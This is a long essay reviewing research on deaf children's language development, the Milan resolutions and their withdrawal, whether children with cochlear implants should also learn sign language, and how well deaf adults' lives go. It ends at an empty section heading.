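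Home-made gestures do not prevent the harm of growing up without sign language. The linguist Jill Morford followed two deaf adolescents who had used such gestures with their families and first encountered ASL at thirteen. Within three years they had replaced most of their gestures with signs, but after seven years they still had severe trouble understanding ASL.

### Lack of sound or lack of language?

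Many deaf children also do worse than hearing children on tests of memory and attention. Some researchers blame the lack of sound, which they think the developing brain needs for more than speech. Others blame the lack of language. Researchers can tell the two explanations apart by studying deaf children who have signed from birth, since these children lack sound but not language.

*Deaf children's non-verbal working memory is impacted by their language experience* compared deaf native signers with hearing children and with deaf children who had started to sign later. The tests involved no words; in one, the children repeated a series of positions in reverse order. The deaf children as a whole did worse than the hearing children, but only because of the late signers. The native signers did as well as the hearing children. There were only eight native signers, so the result would be weak evidence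 alone, but *The Impact of Early Deafness on Brain Plasticity* cites a study by Hall and colleagues in which native signers also matched hearing children in planning and self-control.

Sound may still matter a little. *Sensory experience modulates the reorganization of auditory regions for executive processing* reports that deaf adults were slower than hearing adults on several executive processing tasks, and attributes some of the difference in switching between tasks to early sensory experience. But most of the evidence points to limited access to language, which teachers could have improved, as the larger cause of the difficulties that oral teachers saw in their pupils.

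Claims about language deprivation often extend beyond its effects on language. Humphries, Kushalnagar and colleagues, in *Language acquisition for deaf children* (2012), link it to illiteracy, unemployment, abuse and imprisonment. Tom Humphries, who coined the word "audism", and his co-authors were arguing for a change in medical advice. Their evidence for these wider harms is mainly that the rates are higher among deaf people in general. Poverty and discrimination would also raise those rates, so the evidence from experiments on language itself is much stronger.

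### Deaf children of deaf parents

Comparing deaf children of deaf parents, who have signed since birth, with deaf children of hearing parents seems a simpler way to test the oralists' claim. If signing held children back, the children of deaf parents should read worse, but Gregory and Watson report that they have generally read better.

That does not prove that signing caused the difference. Deaf children with deaf parents usually have inherited deafness, while others may have lost their hearing through meningitis or premature birth, which can also injure the brain. Deaf parents often expect a deaf child, or are at least prepared for one. They can communicate with her from the first day, know which schools are good, and don't spend her early years grieving or waiting for her to speak. Any of these advantages might improve her reading.

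Mayberry's experiments avoid only some of these problems. The people she tested had no known disorder apart from deafness, and she argues that the reasons for a late start, such as a family's distance from a signing school, are unrelated to a child's ability. But nearly all her native signers had deaf parents, so they had the other advantages of such a home as well as early signing. The comparison between the two groups of late learners avoids this problem, since neither group grew up with signing parents.

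The oralists' case depended on signing being harmful, and the confounds matter much less when testing that claim. If signing seriously harmed children's English, a deaf home would have to be very beneficial to hide it, and native signers' near-native English grammar makes such harm hard to believe.

### Why reading stayed poor after signs returned

American schools began to bring signs back around 1970, usually in an approach called "total communication", in which teachers spoke and signed at once. Reading scores barely moved, though they should have risen a great deal if the ban on signs had been the main cause of poor reading. Conrad's contemporaries had tested 17,000 American pupils and found a median reading age of 9.2. In 2000 the psychologist Carol Traxler put the median for deaf pupils between the third and fourth grades, about the level of hearing nine-year-olds. The tests and the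 pupils differed, so the comparison might miss small gains, but it would show a large one.

More recent British evidence looks worse for signing. City St George's, University of London's *Too many deaf children are still failing to learn to read* (2017) describes tests of 129 deaf children in their last year of primary school, 79 who used speech and 50 who used sign language. Both groups read below the level expected for their age, and the signing group scored lower.

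One good reply from supporters of signing is that signing classes and speech classes do not receive the same children. A deaf child who picks up speech easily has little reason to move to a signing class, but one who struggles often ends up there, as Mayberry's late learners did. Signing classes would therefore have lower scores even if they taught better.

The other is that using signs in classrooms did not give children access to them in the first five years of life. Most deaf children still had parents who could not sign, and at school they saw signs from hearing teachers who were still learning them. Many of these teachers signed in English word order while talking, so the children did not see a complete sign language. Mayberry describes an adolescent who had gone through such a school. His teachers could not understand his signing and blamed his speed. A scan showed widespread brain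 damage from birth, which had disrupted his language without anyone at the school being able to tell.

Christine Chamberlain and Mayberry tested this explanation indirectly. They divided deaf adults by their skill in ASL and gave them English reading tests. The skilled signers read at a level between tenth grade and college, and the weak signers at third or fourth grade, with no overlap between the groups. The weak signers' level matches the national median that Traxler reported. The study shows that signing well and reading well often go together. However, the skilled signers may also have had better schooling or more talent for language, so the study does not establish that better signing would have made the others better readers.

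Connie Mayer and Gordon Wells doubted in 1996 that signing could do much for reading at higher levels. Signs do not correspond to English words, so in their view a signing child still has to learn English as a new language, largely from print. Other specialists answer that good signers bring to reading a knowledge of the world and of how stories and arguments work. The skilled readers in Chamberlain and Mayberry's study show that deaf signers can reach a high level, but Mayer and Wells are right that signing does not teach English by itself. English still has to be taught, and poor teaching of reading continued after the oral method ended. Nuffield Foundation's *Too many deaf children are still failing to learn to read* reports that some of the 129 children in the study read at the normal level for their age. The researchers wanted the others to get the specialist help that hearing children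 with dyslexia receive.

If every disappointing result is blamed on signing that came too late or was not good enough, no result can count against signing. A fair test would follow deaf children who have hearing parents, meet fluent signers from infancy, and later get good English teaching. If they read as poorly as other deaf children of hearing parents, language deprivation would be a much weaker explanation of poor reading than Mayberry thinks. Few families have been able to provide these conditions.

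Keeping signs from deaf children therefore did not help most of them to read or lip-read, and it badly harmed those who did not acquire speech. The evidence gives less support to the belief that allowing signs in the classroom would fix these problems. Whether signing hinders a child's speech is a separate question, which researchers can now study best in children with cochlear implants.

### Withdrawing the Milan resolutions

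The series of international congresses that included Milan continued for a century before its members directly challenged the Milan resolutions, in the opening addresses at Hamburg in 1980. Richard Brill, an American educator, wrote that the members recognized they should not pass resolutions on teaching methods, because delegates might not represent the schools in their own countries. The congress instead recommended that every deaf child have the right to "flexible communication" in whatever mode or combination of modes suited the child. Some writers consider this a repudiation of the Milan resolutions, but efsli (2011), the European body for sign language interpreters, considers it a failed attempt and says that a later one in New York also failed.

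In 2008, Deaf organizations began campaigning for a formal rejection and an apology. They got most of this on 19 July 2010 at the congress in Vancouver, where the organizing committee and the British Columbia Deaf Community presented a joint statement. ICED's *A New Era* (2010) rejects all the Milan resolutions that had kept sign languages out of deaf education and says that the committee and the Deaf community "sincerely regret" the effects. The drafters considered both "apology" and "regret" and chose "regret", according to efsli, though people often call the statement an apology. The World Federation of the Deaf's *International Congress of the Deaf (ICED) July 18-22, 2010 Vancouver, Canada* (2010) reports that about 750 people cheered the statement and that it had 600 signatures by the end of the week. The congress chair, Claire Anderson, put it more bluntly in a letter to the activist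 group Audism Free America (2010), calling the Milan decision "quite simply, wrong".

The latest withdrawal of the 1880 Milan resolutions came on 11 July 2025, during a congress in Italy. The World Federation of the Deaf's *Declaration of the 24th International Congress on the Education of the Deaf* (2025) renounces them "fully and unequivocally" in the name of the participants. However, according to the European Union of the Deaf's *Global Deaf Organisations Renounce 1880 Milan Resolutions and Champion Sign Language Rights* (2025), the World Federation, the European Union of the Deaf and Italy's national deaf association issued the declaration. It is therefore safer to read it as the position of Deaf organizations than as a vote by teachers to reverse the 1880 vote.

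The research that helped bring signs back into schools mostly came before Conrad's and Mayberry's. Linguists after Stokoe made it hard to keep calling signs a crude substitute for language, and poor results persuaded many teachers. In Britain, Hansard's *Deaf children* records that the deaf member of parliament Jack Ashley was already asking a minister in 1977 about school leavers' low attainments in reading, speech and lip-reading. Gregory calls Conrad's book a landmark, but American schools had begun to bring signs back before it was published, and long before Mayberry's experiments, so neither can have started the return.

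The congress statements rest mainly on rights. *A New Era* says that Deaf people have an inalienable right to be recognized as a linguistic and cultural minority, and appeals to the United Nations convention on disability. It lists the harms of the Milan resolutions without citing research on them, and it exaggerates in saying that the resolutions removed sign languages from schools around the world, since many American and Scottish schools kept them for years. The 2025 declaration also relies on rights, but it adds language deprivation as a reason and calls on governments to provide sign language from birth and free lessons for families. These measures fit the research on the importance of the early years much better than a demand for signing in schools would.

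The declaration also goes beyond the research in claiming that early signing is essential for healthy cognitive development. That claim is well supported only for children who would otherwise have no full language. The experiments show that a child needs some language she can fully perceive, and people who had one in speech did as well as those who had one in sign. Recommending sign for every deaf baby still makes sense as a precaution, because parents cannot tell early enough whether speech will work. The right to a sign language does not depend on these findings, and would stand even if signing pupils never read better than speaking ones.

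## Do children with cochlear implants still need sign language?

Some clinicians who work with implanted children think it is harmful to recommend sign language to every deaf baby as a precaution. Madell (2017), who had worked in the field for more than fifty years, argues in *The Debate That Never Ends* that hearing parents should use speech exclusively. She writes that families can always learn to sign later, but that learning to sign early "destroys possibilities".

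Madell's side is mainly concerned about time, because children have to learn to make sense of an implant's signal. In *Should all deaf children learn a sign language?* (2015), a debate in the journal *Pediatrics*, Nancy Mellon and the implant surgeon John Niparko argued that an implant leads to strong spoken language only if the child gets intensive practice in listening and talking. Signing takes up some of that time, and it draws the child's eyes from the speaker's mouth to the hands. Hearing parents also sign badly at first. Madell compares this to her own Italian, which she is still learning, and says she would feel sorry for a child who had to learn it from her.

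Some professionals add that signing is so easy that a child who signs will not bother to speak, the same reason oralists gave for excluding signs. Humphries and colleagues report that some families even have to agree in writing to avoid sign language. The researchers reply that nobody has shown that sign languages are easier than spoken ones or that signing reduces a child's motivation to speak.

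Supporters of signing see it as a safeguard in case a child with an implant never acquires a full spoken language. In *Fierce Debate Over Sign-Language Use by Some Deaf Students* (Samuels, 2017), the deaf neuropsychologist Peter Hauser says that professionals often suggest signing only when it is too late for the child to learn it fully.

Both sides want the child to have a full language early. They disagree about how often speech alone provides one and how much signing hinders a child's speech.

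### Spoken language after an implant

Most children gain a great deal from an implant. *Forecasting Spoken Language Development in Children With Cochlear Implants*, a December 2025 study, covers 278 children in Chicago, Melbourne and Hong Kong. Among English-learning children in Chicago, the average score on a test of spoken language rose from 75 before surgery to 292 three years later. Scores at three years varied widely, with a standard deviation of 129, so a child one standard deviation below the average scored about 160 and a child one standard deviation above it scored about 420.

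The Melbourne results are less encouraging because they compare implanted children with hearing children of the same age, whose average is 100. The implanted children averaged 74 before surgery, 85 after two years and 70 after three. About 98 per cent of hearing children score above 70. A child's score on this kind of test falls if she learns more slowly than hearing children, even though she is still learning.

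*Symbolic Play and Novel Noun Learning in Deaf and Hearing Children* reports that before surgery, at an average age of about two, 92 per cent of the 179 implanted children had less spoken language than a typical two-year-old. Three years later, when most were about five, 24 per cent still had not reached that level, while all the hearing children in the study had.

Children who received their implants before the age of two were more likely to reach it, as were children whose parents responded sensitively to them and talked to them in stimulating ways. *Effects of age at cochlear implantation on vocabulary*, a review of 49 studies, concludes that age at surgery is only one of many influences on vocabulary and grammar. Niparko's group found in 2010 that children who received implants earlier gained more, but Hall, Hall and Caselli (2019), in *Deaf children need language, not (just) speech*,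 point out that years after surgery, some children in that study scored near zero, even though they had received implants before eighteen months.

Some children do very well with cochlear implants. A 2025 paper, *Teenagers and Young Adults with Cochlear Implants*, describes 50 people aged 12 to 22 who had received implants at an average age of about sixteen months. All but one used spoken language, and they had attended ordinary schools. But fewer than half of the 109 eligible people took part, their parents were highly educated, and the researchers invited only people who had followed a standard school curriculum. At the other extreme, *Time course from cochlear implant surgery to non-use* (Killan, Cao and colleagues, 2023) examines people in one English region who had received implants as children and no longer used them.

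These results support the insurance argument because parents cannot know at the time of surgery which group their child will join. The 2025 study of three cities used brain scans taken before surgery to try to predict this. If such predictions became reliable, doctors could tell some families that their child was very likely to speak well, and those families would have less need for sign language as insurance.

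### The Geers study

The American psychologist Ann Geers and her colleagues published the most influential evidence against signing in *Pediatrics* in June 2017. They followed 97 children across the United States who received implants between 2002 and 2004 and had them activated at an average age of about 21 months. Parents reported how much they signed, and a family counted as signing if signs made up at least a tenth of the communication the child received.

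The researchers compared three groups:

- children whose families never signed
- children whose families signed at first but stopped within a year or two of the implant (Samuels gives one year and AudiologyOnline gives two)
- children whose families were still signing after that, typically for three years or more

They tested the children's spoken English at ages five to seven and again at nine to eleven. They also measured how easily listeners understood the children's speech and how well the children read. The table combines figures from the abstract, which Gallaudet University reproduces, with Madell's account of the reading results.

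| Result | Families who never signed | Families who signed |
|---|---|---|
| Age-appropriate spoken English | over 70% | 39% (three years or more of signing) |
| Average intelligibility of speech | 70% | 51% |
| Behind in reading, early primary years | 11% | under 20% |
| Behind in reading, late primary years | 23% | over 50% |

"Age-appropriate" meant no more than one standard deviation below the average for hearing children, a standard that about 84 per cent of hearing children meet. The children from families that never signed came fairly close to that rate by the end of primary school. But Hall and colleagues note that 49 per cent of them fell short at the first test, about three times the rate among hearing children.

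Geers and her colleagues concluded that signing had not helped and might have held back the children's listening and speech. Geers told Samuels that other researchers had expected early signs to help children learn to talk, but that "it just didn't come out that way in practice."

### Which families keep signing?

Several critics replied in *Pediatrics* that the study may have confused cause and effect. Children who struggle with speech tend to end up in signing classes, and their parents also have more reason to keep signing at home. Suppose that 100 families all sign before surgery, that signing has no effect on speech, and that 50 of the children learn to speak well. If 40 of those 50 families then stop signing, and 40 of the other 50 continue, signing will look very harmful, because only 20 per cent of the children whose families still sign will speak well, compared with 80 per cent of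 those whose families stopped.

Some children stop signing after they receive implants, and others still use signs. Samuels describes a Philadelphia boy who received implants the day after his first birthday and stopped signing within a few months of their activation, after which his mother stopped too. *Identifying Developmental Language Disorder in Deaf Children with Cochlear Implants* describes a girl who was still in the bottom one per cent for spoken language three years after her operation and still preferred to sign. In an Australian study, *Communication, Psychosocial, and Educational Outcomes of Children with Cochlear Implants*, most parents had expected that their children would not need signs, but 20 to 30 per cent of the children ended up using some.

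Geers and her colleagues conceded that parents may have kept signing because their children were slow to develop speech, as quoted in Healio's *No benefit from sign language use among children with cochlear implants* (2017).

The explanation that successful children left the signing group does not fit every result. Hall and colleagues report that children who signed for a short time had worse English at the later test than children who never signed. If the explanation were complete, the short-term signers should have done at least as well, so the finding suggests that signing might have done some harm.

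In *Methodological Concerns Suspend Interpretations*, Martin, Napoli and Smith (2017) pointed out that the study had no group of families who began signing only after the implant, as parents of a struggling child might, and that it left out 40 eligible children who lacked follow-up data. If the missing children included some whose families turned to signs after a disappointing implant, the remaining non-signers would be mostly children who had done well with their implants. The critics could not show that this had happened, but nobody can rule it out without data on those 40 children.

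Martin, Napoli and Smith also disputed the claim that the groups were alike before surgery. They cited differences between groups in mothers' education (69 per cent against 50 per cent) and in the share of families earning under $50,000 (32 per cent against 43 per cent). The group that continued to sign also had much weaker listening skills at the start. Geers and her colleagues found no statistically significant differences, but with only 97 children in three groups, differences of this size can be real without being statistically significant.

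### What counted as signing?

The other main objection concerned how the study measured signing. In *Operationalization and Measurement of Sign Language*, a letter to the same journal, Naomi Caselli, Wyatte Hall and Diane Lillo-Martin pointed out that the study put ASL in the same category as signed codes for English and did not test how well the parents or children signed. A child whose parents used a few signs while talking counted as exposed to a sign language, though she had little chance of learning one.

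Geers told Samuels that she wanted to study what parents do in practice, because supporters of signing had claimed that any amount of it could help. This is a fair reply, since most hearing parents sign imperfectly and could learn little about their own prospects from a study of fluent signers. The results are evidence against the idea that a little signing greatly improves speech, but they provide almost no evidence about children who learn a full sign language.

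Geers and her colleagues also argued that if the long-term signers had acquired a strong sign language that the English tests missed, it should have shown in their reading, but their reading had fallen further behind. The children's poor reading probably means that many of them also signed poorly, since the skilled signers whom Chamberlain and Mayberry tested read well. Mayer and Wells, however, would doubt that good signing leads to good reading.

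The critics would agree. They think most of the long-term signers had too little of any language and needed better signing from an earlier age, whereas Geers recommended more listening. The study cannot show which remedy would work better, because none of its groups is known to have received good signing.

### Children who learn to sign early

*Deaf Children of Hearing Parents Have Age-Level Vocabulary Growth* (Caselli, Pyers and Lieberman, 2021) compared the ASL vocabularies of 78 deaf and hard-of-hearing children of hearing parents, aged eight months to five and a half years, with those of 104 children whose deaf parents signed. The children of hearing parents who were exposed to ASL before six months of age knew about as many signs for their age as the children of deaf parents, even though most of their own parents were still learning ASL.

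This is good news for hearing parents who worry that they sign too poorly to help their children. But vocabulary is the easiest part of a language to learn from a beginner. After a few lessons, a parent can teach the signs for "dog" and "milk", but not the grammar that late learners of ASL find hardest. The Boston University Deaf Center also cautions in its summary of the study that the families were mostly white and well-resourced, and may have differed from other families in ways that helped their children.

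That study measured only signs, so it does not show how early signing affects speech. A later paper from the same research group, *Learning a Sign Language Does Not Hinder Acquisition of a Spoken Language* (2023), covers 56 deaf and hard-of-hearing children of hearing parents, aged between eight months and five years, who were learning both ASL and spoken English. Parents marked on checklists which words and signs their children knew. Children who knew more signs also tended to know more spoken words. According to the Cleveland Hearing & Speech Center, the children's combined vocabulary in the two languages was similar in size to that of hearing children of the same age.

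The study found that children who knew more signs also knew more spoken words, which is evidence against the idea that signing crowds out speech, but the finding does not show that signs helped them talk. Quick learners and children with attentive parents will pick up more of both, and optimistic parents will tick more boxes on both checklists. A combined vocabulary of normal size can still include few spoken words, which matters to parents who mainly want their child to talk.

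Implanted children with deaf parents provide the cleanest test of whether signing is harmful in itself. Some researchers have suggested that sign language takes over the hearing parts of a deaf child's brain, leaving them less able to process sound when the implant arrives. Children who have signed since birth should then do worst with implants. Hall and colleagues cite three studies that found no such effect:

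- Park and colleagues (2013) found no difference in listening and speech between implanted children of signing deaf parents and those of hearing parents who did not sign.
- Hassanzadeh (2012) found that the signing children did better.
- Davidson, Lillo-Martin and Chen Pichler (2014) could not distinguish the English of implanted signers from that of hearing children who had grown up with deaf parents.

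The last result comes from only five implanted children and twenty hearing ones, according to *Cochlear implantation (CI) for prelingual deafness*. With so few children, the study could have detected only a large effect. Together, the three studies make it very unlikely that fluent signing ruins a child's chance of learning to speak, though they do not rule out a small harm. They also do not address Madell's worry, because a deaf mother who signs fluently gives her child a complete language while the child learns to listen, and a hearing parent who is just starting to sign may not.

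Mercure, St. Clair and colleagues (2025), in *From early communication to bimodal vocabulary acquisition*, followed 31 hearing children of deaf mothers from six months to seven years and found that learning British Sign Language did not hinder their English. Kilmartin, Conroy and Owens (2026), in *Factors Affecting Communication Outcomes for Deaf and Multilingual Learners*, describe growing evidence that deaf children can also manage two spoken languages. These findings suggest that children can learn two languages. But hearing children take in speech all day without effort, so the findings do not settle whether a child with an implant can spare listening time for signing.

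### Biases in both directions

The main risk of selection bias in Geers's study is that some families may sign because speech is failing, which would make signing look worse than it is. In Caselli's study, the main risk is that parents who start signing early may be unusually motivated, which would make signing look better than it is. This helps explain why each side can cite research in its favour. Caselli and Wyatte Hall also wrote to *Pediatrics* against the Geers study and to other researchers in favour of signing, so much of the evidence on that side comes from a small group of people with a settled view. Many clinicians on the other side also have settled views.

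Other comparisons of implanted children do not resolve the conflict. *Impact of ASL Exposure on Spoken Phonemic Discrimination in Adult CI Users* describes one in which 66 children taught with both signs and speech understood more spoken words than 81 taught through speech alone, but only if they had received their implants before age five. In another, children taught through speech alone were easier to understand, while 18 who also signed spoke more fluently on a word-finding test. Many of these children received their implants years later than children do today. Elizabeth Fitzpatrick and her colleagues, who set out their method in *The effects of sign language on spoken language acquisition* (2013), reviewed the research in 2016 and judged the evidence insufficient and of poor quality.

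Researchers also have few hearing families with good signers to study. *Language and Cognitive Development in Bimodal Bilingual Deaf Children in Hearing Families*, published in August 2025, describes in detail three deaf children whose hearing parents sign. These cases can show that success is possible, but not how common it is.

### A trial that could settle it

No ethics committee would let researchers forbid some parents to sign, and few parents would accept an order to sign. Researchers could instead recruit hearing parents soon after the diagnosis, before any implant, and offer a randomly chosen half of them regular visits from a fluent deaf signer, free sign language lessons and a place in a signing playgroup. All the children would have the same access to implants and speech therapy.

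The researchers would compare everyone who received the offer with everyone who did not, whatever the families then did. Parents who stopped signing because their child spoke well would still count in the group that received the offer, so their choice could not distort the comparison. The researchers would have to test ASL and spoken English directly, follow the children until they could read, and track those who stopped wearing their implants. In *Failure to Distinguish Among Competing Hypotheses*, Hall, Schönström and Spellun (2017) asked for several of these features, including a measure of signing during a period fixed in advance.

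Such a trial would have to be much larger than Geers's study. On a test with a standard deviation of 15 points, researchers would need about 140 children in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a five-point difference. If only half the families who received the offer accepted it, the average difference would halve and the trial would need about four times as many children. A trial that size would be feasible only if many hospitals took part.

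If the children whose parents received the offer spoke as well as the others, and fewer of them reached school without a full language, the case for speech alone would fail. If their speech was much worse and their signing little better, Madell would be right about most hearing families. The hardest result to interpret would be slightly weaker speech on average but far fewer children with no language. Parents would then have to decide how much spoken fluency they would risk to lower the chance of their child having no language.

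### What parents can do now

Signing cannot take much time from listening before the implant is switched on, because a profoundly deaf baby hears little or nothing. Caselli and her colleagues found that starting to sign worked best in the first six months, which is before the usual age for surgery. One mother in the Geers study, whose daughter received an implant at eleven months and later spoke as well as her hearing classmates, told Samuels that she was glad to have signed before the implant. Hearing parents therefore have a good reason to begin signing at diagnosis, even if they plan to rely on speech.

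The decision is harder once the child can hear. Signing gives her a language to fall back on only if she sees enough of it to learn it. Studies of hearing bilingual children suggest that a child needs at least 35 per cent of her input in a language to learn it on time, according to Hall and colleagues. That is more than four hours a day for a toddler who is awake for twelve. Few hearing parents can provide this alone, though a signing nursery or a deaf childminder could. The remaining hours of speech would be enough for a hearing child, but a child with an implant catches less of what people say, so those who favour speech alone may be right that she needs more.

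Waiting to offer sign language until a child fails at speech is riskier than Madell acknowledges. Even so, according to *American Sign Language Syntax and Analogical Reasoning Skills*, children who enter a good signing school by the age of six can come close to the language skills of native signers. A child whose speech is far behind at three should therefore not spend several more years in speech-only therapy before anyone offers her sign language.

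Not signing with a child who needs it can do more harm than signing with one who doesn't. Unnecessary signing takes time and perhaps slows a child's progress in speech somewhat, but a child whose implant works poorly and whose parents do not sign may have less language at five than a two-year-old, and some of that loss is permanent. Most families with access to fluent signers should keep signing until tests show that the child's spoken language is normal for her age. Families who can manage only a few signs at dinner give their child little protection if the implant works poorly, so their first step is to find someone who signs well.

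## Are deaf people right about how good their lives are?

Parents who choose between speech and sign are also guessing what kind of life a deaf adult has. Many Deaf adults would tell them that it is a good life and that deafness does not make it worse. Many hearing people discount this because they think that someone who has never heard cannot know what she is missing, or has come to accept a loss. The deficit view rests heavily on the assumption that deafness harms deaf people, so its case depends largely on whether these reports can be trusted.

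Deaf people's reports about their lives combine two claims, that their lives are good and that being able to hear would not have made them better. Someone can judge the first claim very well and still be a poor judge of the second. Most research is about the first.

### Surveys of deaf adults

Rogers, Rowlandson and colleagues looked for every peer-reviewed study of the health of Deaf adults who sign and found 35, most of them about mental health (*Health outcomes in Deaf signing populations*, 2024). The Deaf samples usually did worse than the general population. The table below uses different scales, so the numbers can only be compared within a row.

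| Sample | Measure | Deaf adults | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, 233 | psychological quality of life | 64.2 | 74.1 |
| Austria, 233 | physical quality of life | 68.1 | 76.9 |
| New Zealand, 68 | psychological quality of life | 22.0 | 23.7 |
| New Zealand, 68 | quality of living conditions | 28.1 | 33.7 |
| Spain, 146 | psychological well-being | 24.6 | 27.4 |
| United States, 1,704 | diagnosed depression or anxiety | 24.9% | 21.7% |

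Two surveys in Rochester, New York, also found that a higher percentage of Deaf people had attempted suicide in the past year (2.2 per cent against 0.4, and 1.5 per cent against 0.5). The Deaf percentages represent only about seven people in one survey and three in the other, so they are a reason for concern but only a rough estimate of the rate.

The evidence is poor overall. None of the 35 studies met all the reviewers' standards, and most relied on people's own accounts of their health. Deaf people are also more likely to have suffered abuse or neglect, which damages anyone's mental health. Still, the gaps appear in several countries and are mostly in the same direction, so dismissing them would be unreasonable.

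The New Zealand results give some idea of the cause. Deaf people scored 17 per cent lower on living conditions, compared with 4 to 8 per cent lower on the questionnaire's three other areas of life. The living conditions section covers such things as money, safety, transport, health care and access to information, many of which depend on whether other people have provided interpreters or captions. Scores for living conditions also differed according to how easily people could get an interpreter.

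A Danish study compared the well-being of 246 deaf adults who identified with Deaf people, with hearing people, with both or with neither. The first three groups averaged between 65 and 67 out of 100, while those who felt they belonged with neither Deaf nor hearing people averaged 47. Over half of this last group had another disability, compared with about a quarter of those with a Deaf identity, so not belonging is probably only part of the explanation. But the study does not support the idea that a Deaf identity is a consolation for people who are doing badly.

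*When Education Pays Less* (Palmer, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) found wide gaps between deaf and hearing adults in a much larger American survey. The Census Bureau ran the survey in 2024, and it included 2,954 deaf adults aged 25 to 54. Hearing adults had better psychological well-being, more emotional support and less trouble paying household bills, even after the researchers adjusted for education, age, sex and race. The survey counted as deaf anyone who had a lot of difficulty hearing with a hearing aid or could not hear at all. That group includes both signers and people who lost their hearing at forty, so the results cannot show how Deaf people in particular are doing. Palmer and colleagues also cite a survey of Deaf ASL users in which people with strong ties to the Deaf community widely reported high well-being, and happiness was more closely linked to access to communication at work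 and school than to income or education.

Employment figures have the same limitation. The employment rate of deaf Americans reached a record 58 per cent in 2024 and grew faster over the past decade than the rate for hearing people, according to Disability Scoop's *For Deaf Workers, A Long Road To Closing An Employment Gap* (2026). Deaf and hearing professionals in full-time work had the same median income. However, the National Deaf Center counts anyone who reports serious difficulty hearing as deaf, as Bloom, Palmer and Winninghoff (2026) explain in *Deaf Postsecondary Data from the American Community Survey*.

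Equal pay among full-time professionals seems to conflict with Palmer and colleagues' finding that a degree did much less to ease money troubles for deaf people than for hearing people. Both can be true if many deaf graduates are out of work, work part-time or have jobs below their qualifications. Only 24 per cent of deaf adults have a bachelor's degree, compared with 39 per cent of hearing adults.

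### The dinner table

Many deaf people remember family meals where everyone else was talking. When they asked what was so funny, someone told them it didn't matter. Deaf people call this "dinner table syndrome". In *Considering parental hearing status as a social determinant of deaf population health*, Hall, Smith and colleagues (2018) analyzed a survey that asked 211 deaf adults in Rochester how often, as children, they understood what their relatives said to one another. Of those with hearing parents, 81 per cent answered "sometimes", "a little" or "never". Of the 21 who had a deaf parent and answered the question, four gave one of those answers.

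The 33 people with cochlear implants did no better than the others, but the survey did not record when they had received them, and most of the sample were too old to have had one in early childhood. Recruitment was also mainly among signers, so the survey missed people who got by well enough with speech that they never learned to sign.

Poor communication at home is associated with worse health later. One study that Rogers and colleagues reviewed covered 1,524 deaf adults. Those who had been left out of family conversation were about a third more likely to have had depression or an anxiety disorder. The study may overstate the effect, because depressed people often remember their childhoods as bleaker than they were.

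Studies of young people don't rely on distant memories. Kushalnagar, Topolski and colleagues (2011), in *Mode of Communication, Perceived Level of Understanding, and Perceived Quality of Life*, surveyed 230 deaf and hard-of-hearing young people with an average age of fourteen. Those who understood more of what their parents told them rated their lives as better in many respects, including friendships and self-acceptance. *Predicting Quality of Life and Behavior and Emotion*, a study of nine-year-olds that describes these results, also reports that among 106 children with implants, those who heard better had a better quality of life. Hearing more and signing more may both help because each lets a child follow what her family says.

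If deafness itself made lives worse, one might expect the most deaf to be the least happy. But a study of deaf teenagers found no significant link between quality of life and hearing level, according to Gallaudet University's summary. This is weaker evidence that deafness does no harm than it looks, because moderate hearing loss brings difficulties of its own. A boy who hears half of what his classmates say may be worse off than one who hears nothing and has friends who sign.

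### What deaf children and their parents say

In *Deaf and hard-of-hearing children and adolescents' mental health, Quality of Life*, Aanondsen, Jozefiak and colleagues (2023) asked deaf and hard-of-hearing children in Norway and their parents the same questions. They recruited 106 young people aged 6 to 19, of whom 59 signed and 47 were hard of hearing and used speech. The signing children could answer in written Norwegian and in Norwegian Sign Language. The highest possible score was 28, and the figures for hearing children came from an earlier Norwegian study.

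| Group | Child's own rating | Parent's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Signing | 21.9 written, 21.0 signed | 21.5 |
| Hard of hearing | 22.8 | 23.0 |
| Hearing | 22.2 | 24.7 |

The children's own ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, but parents of deaf and hard-of-hearing children gave lower ratings than parents of hearing children. Aanondsen and colleagues suggest that parents may see hearing loss as more serious than their children do, or may know too little about how the children feel. Another possibility is that the parents of deaf children were less optimistic and more accurate. In the table, parents of signing children gave almost the same rating as their children, while parents of hearing children rated their children's lives much higher than the children did.

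Other studies differ on whether deaf children or their parents rate the children's lives higher. *Psychometric properties of the Inventory of Life Quality in children and adolescents* mentions one in which young deaf children gave the higher ratings, and another in which parents did after their children had received implants.

Between 16 and 18 per cent of the Norwegian children scored in the range that suggests a mental health problem, about twice the 9 per cent among hearing children. The sample is so small that the true figure for signing children could be anywhere from 5 to 30 per cent. The signing children reported more symptoms when the questions were in sign language, which suggests that written questionnaires alone miss some of their distress.

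Deaf people today seem, on average, to be somewhat worse off than hearing people, though the gap is smaller where they can communicate easily, and many rate their lives as good. These findings don't settle whether deafness itself makes their lives worse. The gap might come entirely from other people's failure to sign, provide captions or hire deaf people, and no survey has compared deaf and hearing people in a society that fully accommodated both.

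### The disability paradox

People with many other conditions also rate their lives higher than outsiders expect. Albrecht and Devlieger (1999), in *The disability paradox*, interviewed 153 people with disabilities and found that 54.3 per cent of those with moderate to serious disabilities called their quality of life good or excellent. They called this a paradox because most outsiders thought such lives undesirable. Nearly half of this group gave lower ratings, so the result does not show that disability is harmless.

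Medical staff are among the outsiders who underestimate disabled people's quality of life. Gill (1999), in *Facts About Disability and 'Quality of Life'*, reports that 86 per cent of people paralysed from the neck down rated their lives as average or better, while only 17 per cent of emergency staff expected this. Gill compiled these figures with a group campaigning against assisted suicide, which had a reason to choose striking ones, but other research has also found that outsiders underestimate.

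There are three ways to explain the paradox, and they have different implications for deaf people's reports:

- Disabled people may use the scale differently, so that "good" means "good for someone in my position". *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, a paper on brain-injured patients who are conscious but cannot move, reviews the research and concludes that this happens but cannot explain most of the gap.
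- Outsiders may predict badly. When they imagine a disability, they think about what would change and forget how much of life would stay the same, and they underestimate how well people adapt.
- People may answer a different question from the one the researcher has in mind. *A Matter of Taste?*, a study of people with motor neurone disease who use feeding tubes, found that they did not weigh good against bad or compare their lives with life before the illness. They named the good things they still had.

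If the last explanation is right, a high rating shows that a life contains much good, but it is weak evidence about whether that life would be better without the condition. The second explanation gives hearing people a reason to distrust their first reaction to deafness, which is usually to imagine suddenly losing their hearing.

### The case for discounting the reports

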